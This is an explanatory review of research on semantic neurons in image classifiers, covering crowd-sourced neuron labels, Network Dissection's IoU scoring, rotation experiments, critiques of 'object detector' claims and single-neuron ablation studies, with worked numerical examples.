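# Neurons that respond to recognisable concepts in image models: evidence that they matter for accuracy, and why labelling them by hand does not scale

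## What a neuron in an image classifier is, and what it means to label one

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph one category, such as "bedroom" or "ski resort", from a fixed list. Most classifiers of the past decade or so are neural networks, which are long chains of simple calculations whose numerical settings, called weights, are learned from example photographs. The calculations are divided among thousands of small feature detectors called neurons. Some neurons respond to things people can name, such as beds, snow or aeroplanes, even though each training photograph is marked only with its overall category, not with the objects in it. Researchers call these neurons semantic. Since the mid-2010s, they have studied whether a network needs its semantic neurons to classify correctly, and whether people can work out what thousands of neurons respond to by inspecting them.

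### From pixels to a category

To a computer, a colour photograph is three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional neural network passes these grids through a series of layers, each of which turns one stack of grids into another. The course notes *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)* give the example of a small network that sorts 32-by-32-pixel pictures into ten categories. Its convolutional layer has 12 filters and turns the three colour grids into 12 new ones of the same size. A step called ReLU then replaces every negative number with zero. Pooling halves the width and height, often by keeping only the largest number in each two-by-two block. The final layer is fully connected, which means that each of its outputs depends on every number in the layer before. It produces one score per category, and the network's answer is the category with the highest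 score. Classifiers used in practice repeat the convolution, ReLU and pooling steps many times before the final layer.

A filter is a small block of weights. At each position it multiplies the numbers in a small window of the image by its weights, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. On a colour image, a window five pixels square needs 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 weights. If x(p) stands for the numbers in the window at position p, w for the weights and b for the bias, the response after ReLU is

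a(p) = max(0, w · x(p) + b).

Sliding a three-pixel-wide filter with weights 1, 0, −1 and no bias along a row of pixels with brightness 9, 9, 9, 2, 2, 2 gives 0, 7, 7, 0. The filter responds where the pixels change from bright to dark, going left to right, and gives zero elsewhere. On the mirror image of the row, it would give −7 at the edge, which ReLU turns into zero, so the filter ignores edges in the opposite direction. In two dimensions, the responses form a grid called the activation map, which shows how strongly the filter responds at each place in the image.

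The weights stay the same at every position because a feature worth detecting in one part of a picture is usually worth detecting in another. There are therefore two ways to count neurons. The first layer of AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, applies each of its 96 filters at 55 × 55 positions. The course notes count every application as a neuron, which gives 290,400, while people who label neurons count 96. For them a neuron, or unit, is one learned detector together with its whole map. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) likewise gives a single channel of a convolutional network as one of the simplest cases of a unit, though its definition also includes combinations of neurons. Counting 96 makes more sense for labelling because all 3,025 applications of a filter detect the same thing.

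Filters in the second layer take all of the first layer's activation maps as input, so they can respond to combinations such as a corner or a stripe. They also cover more of the picture. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) explains that two stacked layers of three-by-three filters cover a window of five by five pixels, and three cover seven by seven. Pooling widens the window further. A neuron late in the network draws on a large part of the photograph and can respond to something as big and variable as a bed, but its activation map is coarser, often only 14 by 14 values.

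Nobody chooses the features that the intermediate neurons detect. Those features result from training, which adjusts all the weights in small steps until the final scores match the categories of the training photographs.

Vision transformers, a newer design, cut the image into square patches and turn each patch into a list of numbers. An operation called attention mixes information between patches at any distance, whereas a convolutional filter covers only its own window. Between rounds of attention, fully connected layers process each patch separately with the same weights. The neurons that researchers label in a vision transformer are the units of these fully connected layers, as in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022). Each neuron gives one value per patch, so its values also form a rough map of the image.

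### The networks and their photographs

Most experiments on labelled neurons use a handful of well-known networks. AlexNet, by Krizhevsky and colleagues, won the ImageNet contest in 2012 and has five convolutional layers. VGG-16, by Simonyan and Zisserman, is deeper, with 13 convolutional layers that all use three-by-three filters, followed by three fully connected layers. Its convolutional layers contain 4,224 neurons. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet in versions of 18 to 152 layers. ResNet's shortcut connections add the input of a block of layers to the block's output, so information can also travel around the block. Each Inception module runs filters one, three and five pixels wide side by side and stacks their maps. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Going Deeper with Convolutions*, entered a 22-layer version in the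 ImageNet contest as GoogLeNet, which was later called InceptionV1.

Two collections of photographs also recur. ImageNet supplied the photographs for a contest that began in 2010, which Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). ImageNet's standard training set has about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories, each centred on one main object. Places contains photographs of scenes. Its Places365 version has 1.8 million training photographs in 365 categories, such as airfield and ski resort, and another 100 photographs per category for testing.

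A neuron's label can mean something different in an object classifier than in a scene classifier. In ImageNet, "warplane" is one of the output categories, so a neuron that responds to warplanes may be an early version of that output. In Places, the output categories are scenes such as "airfield" or "runway", and an aeroplane is only a clue to them. Class selectivity, which measures how strongly a neuron favours one output category, is therefore a different property from responding to something people can name, although one neuron can have both.

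### How a neuron gets its label

A neuron in a late layer has thousands of weights, too many to interpret by reading them, so researchers study its behaviour. They run a large collection of photographs through the network, record the neuron's activation map for each, and select the photographs with the strongest responses, called exemplar images. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* keeps 15 of these per neuron and marks the regions in each where the neuron's response is in the top 1% of all its responses. People then label the neuron by writing a word, phrase or sentence that describes what the marked regions have in common.

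Without the marks, a labeller could not tell whether a neuron was responding to the bed, the lamp, the window or the carpet in a photograph of a bedroom. But even a labeller who looks carefully at every marked region can choose a poor label. One neuron in the same paper responds to patches of grass near animals but not to grass without animals. The label "grass" would correctly describe every marked region, but it would be a poor label because it leaves out the animals.

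Oikarinen and colleagues say that a good label should describe which inputs produce a high activation and which do not. They illustrate this with six pictures, of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and an imaginary neuron that responds only to the first three. "Dog" is too narrow a label because it leaves out the cat, and "animal" is too broad because it also covers the last three pictures. The right label is "pet". Someone who saw only the three exemplar images would find "animal" and "pet" equally good, because the two labels differ only on the pictures that did not activate the neuron, and exemplar images leave those out by design. This is a weakness of the method itself, so it affects patient experts as much as hurried volunteers.

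Another way to label a neuron is to have a computer score how much the neuron's active regions overlap with the outlines of known objects, though this only works for objects on a list drawn up beforehand. A computer can also generate an artificial image that activates the neuron as strongly as possible. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) points out that a person typically still has to inspect such images and judge whether they make sense. Some neurons respond to several unrelated things (dog faces and cupcakes, in one case), so the labeller has to choose between a list and a vague phrase.

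### Ablation, overall accuracy and class accuracy

A label describes what makes a neuron respond, but not whether the rest of the network uses the response. To find that out, researchers ablate the neuron by forcing its output to a fixed value, usually zero, and then measure what the network can no longer do. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes doing this by setting the output to zero and leaving the rest of the network unchanged, without retraining. Retraining would let the remaining neurons take over the ablated neuron's role, and the experiment would then measure how well the network recovers from damage.

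The measured effect of ablating a neuron depends on whether accuracy is calculated for one class or for all classes together. Suppose a classifier that distinguishes ten kinds of room is tested on 1,000 new photographs, 100 of each kind. It classifies 800 correctly, including 90 of the 100 bedrooms, so its overall accuracy is 80% and its class accuracy for bedrooms is 90%. If ablating a neuron that responds to beds reduces the number of correctly classified bedrooms to 40 and changes nothing else, class accuracy for bedrooms drops by 50 percentage points, while overall accuracy drops by five, to 75%.

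With more categories the two figures drift further apart. In a test the size of the one for Places365, with 36,500 photographs, the same 50 lost bedrooms would lower overall accuracy by about 0.14 percentage points. Even a network that failed on every single bedroom would lose at most 0.27 points. An experimenter who looked only at overall accuracy could easily conclude that the neuron did nothing. (The opposite error is possible too: a network that answers "bedroom" to everything has perfect class accuracy for bedrooms.)

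To guard against that second error, Bau and colleagues measure how well the network tells one category from all the others, giving equal weight to images in the category and images outside it. Random guessing scores 50% on this test, but only 0.27% when the task is to pick one of 365 scene categories. A fall to 53% on their test would therefore leave the network barely better than guessing, though 53% would be a respectable accuracy for choosing among all 365 categories.

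### Two claims, and why they can come apart

The usual case for labelling neurons by machine is that semantic neurons matter for accuracy and that people cannot label enough of them well enough.

The claim that semantic neurons matter for accuracy has a weak form and a strong form. The weak form is that ablating a semantic neuron may lower the network's accuracy, which would not be very surprising, since ablating almost any working part might do so. The strong form is that ablating it may lower accuracy more than ablating another neuron from the same layer. Only the strong form would show that a neuron's usefulness is related to whether it can be named. The intuitive argument for the claim is that training only pushes the network to classify images correctly, so if a neuron that detects beds appears, it presumably helps.

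A neuron that responds to beds may matter little for the network's accuracy. Several neurons may respond to beds, so losing one may have little effect. The later layers may give the neuron's output little weight. The neurons people find easy to name may also be just the simple ones, with most of the classifying done by neurons, or combinations of neurons, that nobody can name. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) treats it as an open question whether meaningful neurons help or harm a network's ability to generalise, that is, to classify photographs it was not trained on.

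The second claim, that labelling neurons by hand does not scale, is about the labour involved. One person spending a minute on each neuron would need about 70 hours to label the convolutional layers of VGG-16, which is tedious but feasible once. Having three people label every neuron would take 211 hours in total. The labels would be of little use for another network, or even for the same design trained again, because its neurons would have to be examined from scratch. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* argues that methods based on visualisation do not suit large-scale analysis because they leave much of the interpreting to human users. Labellers may also describe the same neuron differently, and some neurons may end up with no usable description.

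If a classifier's accuracy depends on its semantic neurons, labelling them helps to explain how it reaches its answers, and if people cannot supply the labels, a machine should. Research has moved in this direction, and *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) describes a shift from manual visualisation towards increasingly automated methods, with parallel work on language models. But there would be too few people to label neurons by hand even if no classifier needed its semantic neurons. Automatic labelling would then produce many accurate descriptions of neurons that make little difference to the result. Some of these descriptions would still be useful, for example to someone auditing a network for neurons that respond to human faces.

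## The first neuron labels, from crowd workers in 2015 and labelled pixels in 2017

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) asked crowd workers to name the neurons of two image classifiers, and presented the results at a conference in 2015 as *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*. Both used the AlexNet design. One had learned ImageNet's 1,000 object categories, and the other 205 scene categories from 2.4 million photographs in Places. The scene classifier picked the right scene for 50% of its test photographs. Its training labels named only the scenes, so a neuron that responded to beds would be a by-product of learning to tell scenes apart.

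Zhou and colleagues first checked whether objects mattered to the scene classifier's answers. They took correctly classified photographs in which people had outlined the objects. They then deleted the objects one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal lowered the correct scene's score least, until the classifier got the scene wrong. The bed was among the last objects left in 87% of bedrooms, compared with 28% for the wall and 21% for the window. The bookcase was among the last left in 96% of bookstores. The classifier clearly relied on beds and bookcases. But the experiment changed only the photographs, so it did not show whether the information about beds was in a few neurons or spread over hundreds.

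### What the crowd workers saw and wrote

Zhou and colleagues found the part of each exemplar image that a neuron responds to by covering a patch 11 pixels square, running the altered image through the network and recording how much the neuron's response changed. They repeated this at about 5,000 positions per image and averaged the results over the neuron's exemplar images. In the last convolutional layer, the region that affected a neuron's response was 72 pixels wide on average, although in theory it could be up to 195 pixels wide. The researchers used these regions, together with the activation maps, to cut out the relevant part of each image.

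Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then saw the 60 cut-out images that activated one neuron most strongly. In their own words, they wrote down what the images had in common, for example "car", "blue" or "vertical lines". They then marked every image that did not fit and assigned their label to one of six types: simple elements and colours, materials and textures, regions and surfaces, object parts, objects, or scenes. To catch careless work, the task included three images to which the neuron responded very negatively, and workers could not submit until they had marked these as misfits.

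Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, add that three workers described each neuron independently and stated how confident they were. Each neuron then got a single label, which was the most common description or, if all three differed, the most confident one.

The precision of a label is the share of images that fit it. If a worker writes "lamp" and marks nine of the 60 images as misfits, the precision is 51/60, or 85%. When Zhou and colleagues compared the types of concept in each layer, they counted only neurons with a precision above 75%. About 60% of the neurons in each layer met that threshold.

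Precision depends partly on how the worker worded the label, since "furniture" fits more images than "armchair". The same worker also judged which images fit the label. Precision covers only a neuron's 60 strongest responses, so a neuron that responded to 60 lamps but not to thousands of other lamps would have a precision of 100%.

### Object detectors in a network taught only scene names

Zhou and colleagues found that 141 of the 256 neurons (55%) in the scene classifier's last convolutional layer detected objects. Many objects had several detectors: 15 neurons responded to buildings, nine to people at different sizes or doing different things, and six to lamps, each to a different kind. The object classifier had fewer object detectors and more neurons for simple patterns and object parts, even though it had learned to name objects. Its detectors reflected the categories it had learned,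 with 15 neurons responding to dogs and several more to dogs' legs and bodies.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the scene classifier had formed detectors for objects such as lamps and buildings because those objects appear most often in its photographs. They used 8,220 photographs of the same 205 kinds of scene, in which people had outlined every object. The correlation between how often an object appeared and how many neurons detected it was 0.54. They also worked out which object best distinguished each kind of scene from the others. The number of kinds of scene that an object distinguished best had a higher correlation with the number of neurons that detected it, at 0.84.

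So the network mostly formed detectors for objects that help to tell scenes apart, as one would expect if semantic neurons matter for accuracy. This evidence is indirect, because nobody removed a neuron and measured the effect. Removing any one of the 15 building neurons would probably change little, because the other 14 would remain.

### Outlining concepts once instead of inspecting every neuron

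*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced the crowd workers with a calculation. The method compares the regions where a neuron is active to outlines that people have already drawn around known objects, and names the neuron after the best match.

The outlines come from Broden (the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset), which combines five older collections. Zhou (2017), in the conference talk *Network Dissection*, said it has 63,305 images. Broden covers 1,197 concepts: 584 kinds of object, 468 scenes, 234 parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. (These add up to more than 1,197, presumably because some words belong to more than one type.) For objects, parts and materials, the labels mark individual pixels. Scene and texture labels apply to whole images, and a program assigned the colours. One pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's left front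 leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Bau and colleagues merged synonyms and dropped any concept with fewer than ten images.

To label a neuron, the method first runs every Broden image through the network and records the neuron's activation maps. It then sets a threshold T so that only the top 0.5% of all the values in those maps exceed it:

P(a > T) = 0.005.

In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, each neuron produces a 13 × 13 map for every image, which gives it about 10.7 million values across Broden. The neuron counts as active at the highest 53,500 or so. Because each neuron has its own threshold, a neuron with weak responses marks about as much area as one with strong responses.

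The activation map is much coarser than the outlines, so the method enlarges it to the same size, filling in the new pixels by blending the nearest original values. Every pixel at or above T then belongs to the neuron's marked region. If M(x) is the set of marked pixels in image x and L(x) the set of pixels that people labelled with a concept, the score for that neuron and that concept is

IoU = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| ÷ Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|.

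IoU stands for intersection over union. The top of the fraction counts the pixels that are in both sets, the bottom counts those in at least one, and both sums run over all images that have labels of the concept's type. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neuron might be a lamp detector and that there are just four images:

| Image | Marked by the neuron | Lamp pixels | In both | In at least one |
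|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedroom | 400 | 500 | 300 | 600 |
| Study | 200 | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Kitchen with a vase and no lamp | 300 | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| Hotel lobby | 0 | 1,100 | 0 | 1,100 |
| Total | 900 | 2,500 | 400 | 3,000 |

The score is 400/3,000, or about 0.13. The vase and the undetected lamps in the lobby both lower it. The lobby lamps would not have affected the crowd workers' precision, because the workers saw only the 60 images that activated the neuron most strongly, and the lobby image did not activate it.

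Bau and colleagues call a neuron a detector for a concept if the IoU is above 0.04, and if several concepts pass, they label the neuron with the highest-scoring one. The cut-off is generous: in the example, an overlap of 131 pixels would be enough, although 769 of the neuron's 900 marked pixels would lie outside any lamp and 2,369 of the 2,500 lamp pixels would be unmarked.

Scores are low partly because of how the method works. If a neuron's marks cover 0.5% of the pixels and a concept covers 5%, the IoU cannot exceed 0.1, even if every mark is in the right place. With the same marks, a concept that covers more than 12.5% of the pixels cannot reach the 0.04 cut-off. Good detectors score well above the cut-off but far below 1. The highest score among the examples on Bau and colleagues' project page is 0.293, for a train detector in a ResNet.

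The choice of threshold also affects which label a neuron gets. In the journal version, Zhou and colleagues describe one neuron sensitive to paintings and another sensitive to horses. Both get the label "brown" if the threshold is looser than 0.5%. With a tighter threshold, the method finds fewer objects.

### How many neurons got a label

Zhou, Bau and Torralba, in *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, a workshop paper from 2017, counted the neurons with object labels in the last convolutional layer of four networks:

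| Network | Trained on | Neurons in the layer | Object detectors | Share | Different objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 256 | 49 | 19% | 21 |
| AlexNet | Places | 256 | 81 | 32% | 40 |
| ResNet, 152 layers | ImageNet | 2,048 | 858 | 42% | 75 |
| ResNet, 152 layers | Places | 2,048 | 774 | 38% | 84 |

An AlexNet trained to recognise scenes had more object detectors than one trained to recognise objects, which matches the crowd workers' labels. A ResNet trained on scenes had fewer object detectors than one trained on objects, but they covered a wider range of objects. The ResNet trained on ImageNet had more than 11 neurons for each object it detected, with the most for dogs.

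Counting every type of concept raises the share. For an AlexNet trained on 205 scene categories, MIT CSAIL, which developed the method, reports labels for 102 of the 256 neurons after 1.2 million training steps, covering 64 concepts, and for 99 neurons after 2.4 million steps, covering 61 concepts. Both counts are about 40% of the layer, so the method leaves most of its neurons unlabelled. In earlier layers, most labels are colours and textures, and objects and parts become common only towards the end of the network.

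Bau and colleagues measure a network's interpretability by the number of different concepts it detects. ResNet detected the most, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, and the order stayed the same when they changed the 0.04 cut-off. The number of neurons that count as detectors changed, however, so a figure such as 40% depends as much on the cut-off as on the network. Wide layers also have an advantage, since 2,048 neurons have more chances to match a rare concept than 256. When Zhou and colleagues divided the number of concepts by the number of neurons, VGG ranked first.

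### How the computed labels compare with human ones

Bau and colleagues used Mechanical Turk again to check the labels. Raters saw 15 example images with the active patches highlighted, along with a word or phrase, and answered yes or no to whether it described most of the patches. Some of the phrases were the computed labels and others were descriptions that workers had written for the 2015 study, but the raters did not know which were which.

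The comparison covers only neurons for which raters had already accepted the human description. In this table, the second column gives their number, and the last two columns show how often raters accepted each kind of label:

| Layer of AlexNet | Neurons with an accepted human description | Human description | Network Dissection label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
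| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

People did better in every layer, but the selection favours them because one group of raters had already approved each human description before a second group saw it. The second group still rejected 9% of these descriptions in the last layer and 24% in layer 2.

The gap between computed and human labels depends on the type of concept. Zhou and colleagues report that for object neurons in the last layer, raters accepted 75% of the computed labels and 90% of the human ones. The computed labels did slightly better for scenes, at 86% against 81%, but far worse for textures, at 39% against 96%. Broden has only 47 textures, while people can describe a pattern in any words they like.

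Some disagreements are about which aspect of the images to name. For one neuron in the fourth layer, a worker had written "horizontal lines" and the computed label was "crosswalk". For another, the workers had written "windows" and the computed label was "chequered". Looking at the images does not settle whether "windows" or "chequered" is right, since a façade full of windows looks much like a chequered pattern.

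People found acceptable descriptions for 194 of the 256 neurons in the last layer (76%), while the computed method labelled about 40% of the same layer in a separately trained network of the same design. Of those 194 neurons, 114 responded to objects. The 2015 count found more object detectors, 141, but did not require a second group of raters to approve each label.

### Mixing the neurons without losing accuracy

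In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues reported that random mixtures of neurons looked just as meaningful as individual ones, which raised doubts about whether single neurons are the right things to label. If so, there would be nothing special about a neuron that responds to beds, and labellers would find a theme in any mixture they were given.

Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating the last convolutional layer of AlexNet. A rotation replaces each neuron with a weighted sum of all the neurons, chosen so that no information is lost. With only two neurons, one for beds (a₁) and one for snow (a₂), a rotation by 45 degrees gives

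r₁ = (a₁ + a₂)/√2 and r₂ = (a₂ − a₁)/√2.

A bed that produces a response of 10 in the bed neuron and 0 in the snow neuron now gives r₁ = 7.1 and r₂ = −7.1. Snow that produces responses of 0 and 10 gives r₁ = 7.1 and r₂ = 7.1. The first mixture, r₁, is the same for both, so it doesn't distinguish beds from snow. But the original bed response can still be recovered, because (r₁ − r₂)/√2 = a₁. If the next layer applies this reverse step first, the network's answers stay exactly the same.

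For the real layer, Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to all 256 neurons and ran Network Dissection on the resulting mixtures. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Smaller rotations caused smaller losses. By this measure, individual neurons match concepts much better than random mixtures do, contrary to the 2013 finding. Some mixtures still looked convincing. One seemed to detect heads and had highly consistent exemplar images, but its IoU over all of Broden was lower than that of the best single neuron. Such a mixture could easily mislead people who judge by exemplar images alone.

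The journal version also tests whether a network can learn to use rotated neurons without being given the reverse rotation. Zhou and colleagues froze the convolutional layers of an AlexNet that classified scenes with 50.3% accuracy, and retrained its fully connected layers from scratch. Accuracy rose to 51.9% with the original neurons and to 51.7% with the rotated ones.

A network can therefore lose most of its nameable neurons and remain as accurate as before. This weakens the argument that a classifier needs semantic neurons because it needs to recognise beds, since the information it needs about beds can be spread across many neurons that nobody could name. However, an unrotated network might still depend heavily on its bed neuron. Rotation doesn't test this, because it keeps everything the neuron contributed, whereas ablation removes that contribution.

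Training lines concepts up with single neurons even though accuracy does not require it. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, trace this to ReLU, the step that replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU acts on each neuron separately. Reordering the neurons or multiplying each by a positive number gives the same result before or after ReLU, but a general rotation does not. So ReLU makes individual neurons different from mixtures of them.

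Godfrey and colleagues repeated the rotation test on three networks trained on ImageNet. In a standard ResNet-50, the share of neurons with a label fell with rotation, as it had in AlexNet. The share stayed level in a ResNet-50 they trained without the ReLU at the end of each block, and it rose in ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network that also lacks an activation function at that point. Before rotation, both of these networks had far fewer labelled neurons than the standard ResNet-50. Even with few labelled neurons, the modified ResNet-50 classified 76.1% of ImageNet test photographs correctly.

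Networks with more concept detectors are not consistently more accurate. Adding batch normalisation, a step that rescales each layer's values during training, raised AlexNet's accuracy on scenes from 50.0% to 50.5% but greatly reduced the number of concepts it detected. Tripling the number of neurons in the last convolutional layer and removing the fully connected layers produced many more detectors, but accuracy fell by half a percentage point. When Bau and colleagues reused the features of many networks to recognise what people in photographs are doing, networks with more object detectors tended to do better. But networks trained on labelled photographs and networks trained without labels form two separate clusters, and the difference between them could explain most of that pattern. The network whose features worked best, a ResNet trained on ImageNet, had fewer kinds of object detector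 than the same design trained on Places.

### What the outlines cost, and what they leave out

Network Dissection still relies on human labour, though people now label pixels instead of neurons. Neither version of the paper reports how much work it took to annotate the source collections, but Broden's averages give a sense of the scale. Broden has 584 kinds of object with an average of 491 images each, so people had to label an object in an image about 287,000 times, and the parts add another 200,000. By comparison, to label all 1,376 neurons in AlexNet's five convolutional layers from 60 exemplar images each, one person would have to look at about 83,000 images. If three people each labelled every neuron, they would look at about 248,000 in total.

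For a single AlexNet, labelling the neurons by hand may well be less work, but Broden can be reused on other networks without any new labelling. Bau and colleagues applied it to 24 networks, including one with random weights and ten that had learned from tasks such as colouring in black-and-white photographs or solving jigsaw puzzles. Each additional network takes only computing time, about half an hour for an 18-layer ResNet with a later, streamlined version of the code. Zhou and colleagues give this as a reason for using the method, because human evaluation does not scale to networks as large as ResNet.

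Labels can only come from Broden's fixed list of concepts, so a neuron that responds to something outside the list can never get the right label, however clear its exemplar images are. Zhou and colleagues give the corner of a room as an example of a concept that is hard to name and missing from the list. A neuron may also get no label because it is too specific. For example, one that responds only to the legs of wooden stools overlaps with a small part of all the chairs in Broden, so its score for "chair" may fall below the 0.04 needed for a label.

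A neuron can also respond to more than its label covers. One of GoogLeNet's two best-matching neurons for "airplane" also responds to white ellipsoids. The method keeps only the best-scoring concept, so the label "airplane" leaves out anything else the neuron responds to. Later work has eased some of these limits, for example by using a segmentation model to outline objects in new photographs or by combining several concepts in one label.

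An unlabelled neuron may therefore be one that nobody could describe, or one that any crowd worker would have named immediately. Researchers who ablate labelled and unlabelled neurons and compare the damage cannot distinguish these two cases from the labels alone.

### Does a butterfly detector detect butterflies?

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, object to the term "object detector". They ran the ImageNet training photographs through AlexNet, kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly, and recorded how strongly individual neurons responded to each. For each neuron, they calculated what share of the 60 images that activated it most strongly came from the same ImageNet category, instead of asking people to judge the images.

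For one neuron in the first fully connected layer, 59 of the 60 images showed monarch butterflies, a precision of 98%, far above the 2015 study's 75% cut-off. But the full set had 1,241 monarchs, so those 59 were only 5% of them, which makes the neuron a poor monarch detector. The other monarchs were scattered over the whole range of responses, and 72 did not activate the neuron at all.

Lowering the threshold catches more monarchs but also more images of other things. Gale and colleagues looked for the threshold with the best trade-off and found that more than 99% of the images above it were not monarchs. The figure is so high partly because monarchs are rare. A threshold that excluded nine out of ten other images would still let in about 72,000 of them, against at most 1,241 monarchs. The neuron does respond more to monarchs than to most other things, but its response alone is poor evidence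 that a given photograph shows one.

Class selectivity can mislead in a similar way. It compares a neuron's average response to its top category, the one with the highest average, with its average response to all other categories. Many neurons output zero for most photographs, so the average for the other categories is close to zero, and a slightly higher average for the top category is enough to give a high score. One neuron in the second fully connected layer had a selectivity of 0.94, yet only 11 of the 100 images that activated it most strongly came from its top category.

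Gale and colleagues also examined neurons that Network Dissection had labelled "bus". There were seven in VGG-16 and 17 in GoogLeNet, both trained on Places, and 25 in a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet. They showed these networks 100,000 ImageNet photographs, including 300 from the three bus categories. No neuron had more than 58 buses among the 100 images that activated it most. In the GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, the neuron with the highest IoU for "bus" had no buses among its top 100.

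That last result is hard to reconcile with the label, but the others are less damaging. For one of the two VGG-16 neurons with the highest IoU, 45 of the top 100 images showed buses, when chance would give fewer than one. The neuron responds especially strongly to buses, but it responds to other things too.

These tests are stricter than the original ones in some respects. The workers in the 2015 study could write "dog", whereas ImageNet splits dogs into many breeds, so a neuron that responds to all dogs equally would have low precision for each breed. The monarch neuron comes from a fully connected layer, which the crowd workers did not label. In the last convolutional layer, which they did label, the highest precision for any ImageNet category was 77% on the top 100 images.

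In a separate experiment, Gale and colleagues generated 100 artificial pictures for each neuron, designed to activate it as strongly as possible. At least five people looked at each neuron's pictures and said whether they showed a common object, animal or place. At least 80% of viewers answered yes for only 4.3% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer. In the earlier study with real photographs, 114 of 256 neurons, or 45%, had an accepted description classed as an object. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the networks had learned from different photographs and Gale and colleagues told people to answer no if the pictures shared only a colour, shape or texture. Still, the tenfold difference suggests that the number of neurons counted as recognisable depends heavily on which pictures people see and what question they answer.

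Gale and colleagues accept that what counts as a detector is partly a matter of definition. They suggest that a neuron might count as one if, at some threshold, it detects more instances of its target than it misses and responds to its target more often than to anything else. None of the neurons they examined came close to meeting this standard. They propose that such neurons respond to features only loosely associated with an object, such as a pattern more common on monarch butterflies than elsewhere. These neurons could still be useful to the classifier, since later layers combine their responses with those of hundreds of others. Gale and colleagues cite an ablation study in which removing the most selective neurons tended to harm classification of the matching categories more than of the rest.

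## Removing one neuron at a time

In 2018, two groups of researchers removed neurons from image classifiers one by one and came to opposite conclusions. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues found in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* that neurons with a clear favourite class mattered no more than other neurons. Zhou, Sun and colleagues replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that removing a single neuron can halve a network's ability to recognise a class. Most, but not all, of the disagreement comes from how the two groups measured damage.

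### Neurons with a favourite class

Morcos and colleagues at DeepMind used three networks. The smallest was fully connected and classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. An 11-layer convolutional network sorted the tiny colour photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten classes, and a 50-layer ResNet sorted ImageNet photographs into 1,000.

In these experiments, ablating a neuron meant setting its whole activation map to zero. Setting neurons to their average output instead did more damage in the CIFAR-10 networks, probably because many neurons output zero for most photographs, so zero is closer to their usual value than the average is. However, *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* (Amjad, Liu and Geiger, 2018) reports a few cases in which the average did slightly less damage.

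In their first experiments, Morcos and colleagues removed more and more neurons in random order. Networks trained on shuffled labels, which they could only memorise, lost accuracy sooner than networks trained on correct labels. The researchers also trained 200 networks of one design on the same CIFAR-10 photographs. As neurons were removed, the five networks that did best on new photographs lost accuracy more slowly than the five that did worst. Good classifiers therefore seemed to depend less on any single neuron, which raised the question of whether the neurons that researchers single out are exceptions.

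To identify these neurons, Morcos and colleagues used an index of class selectivity borrowed from neuroscience:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) ÷ (μ_max + μ_rest).

Here μ_max is the neuron's average response to the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average response to all the other classes. A convolutional neuron's response to an image is the average of the values in its activation map. A neuron that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to only one class scores 1.

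The index depends on the number of classes. Suppose a neuron responds with 6 to four kinds of room that contain beds and with 0 to everything else. In a classifier with ten classes, μ_rest is 18/9 = 2 and the selectivity is 4/8 = 0.5. In a classifier with 365 classes, μ_rest is 18/364 ≈ 0.05 and the selectivity is 0.98, although the neuron responds to the same four kinds of room.

Morcos and colleagues then removed each neuron in turn and measured how much the network's loss on test images rose. Loss is a penalty that grows as the network gives the correct class a lower probability. They compared the neurons' selectivity with these rises in loss using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other and about 0 if they are unrelated.

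On MNIST, the correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095, so selective neurons were barely more important than others. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing selective neurons tended to do less damage. In the ImageNet network, highly selective neurons were no more important than unselective ones. Morcos and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the tests with mutual information, a measure that can also be high for neurons that carry some information about many classes.

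The CIFAR-10 figure combines neurons from all layers, which can be misleading. In deeper layers, neurons were more selective and removing one did less damage. Selective neurons would therefore look unimportant in the combined ranking even if selectivity made no difference within any layer. Amjad and colleagues found this kind of reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, when they removed groups of neurons from small fully connected networks. Selectivity predicted importance poorly across the whole network but usefully within a single layer, at least in networks with ReLU.

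Morcos and colleagues also looked at each layer separately. Most of the negative correlation between selectivity and importance came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. People mostly find neurons for beds or buses in late layers, so the paper's suggestion that highly selective neurons may harm a network has less support for these neurons.

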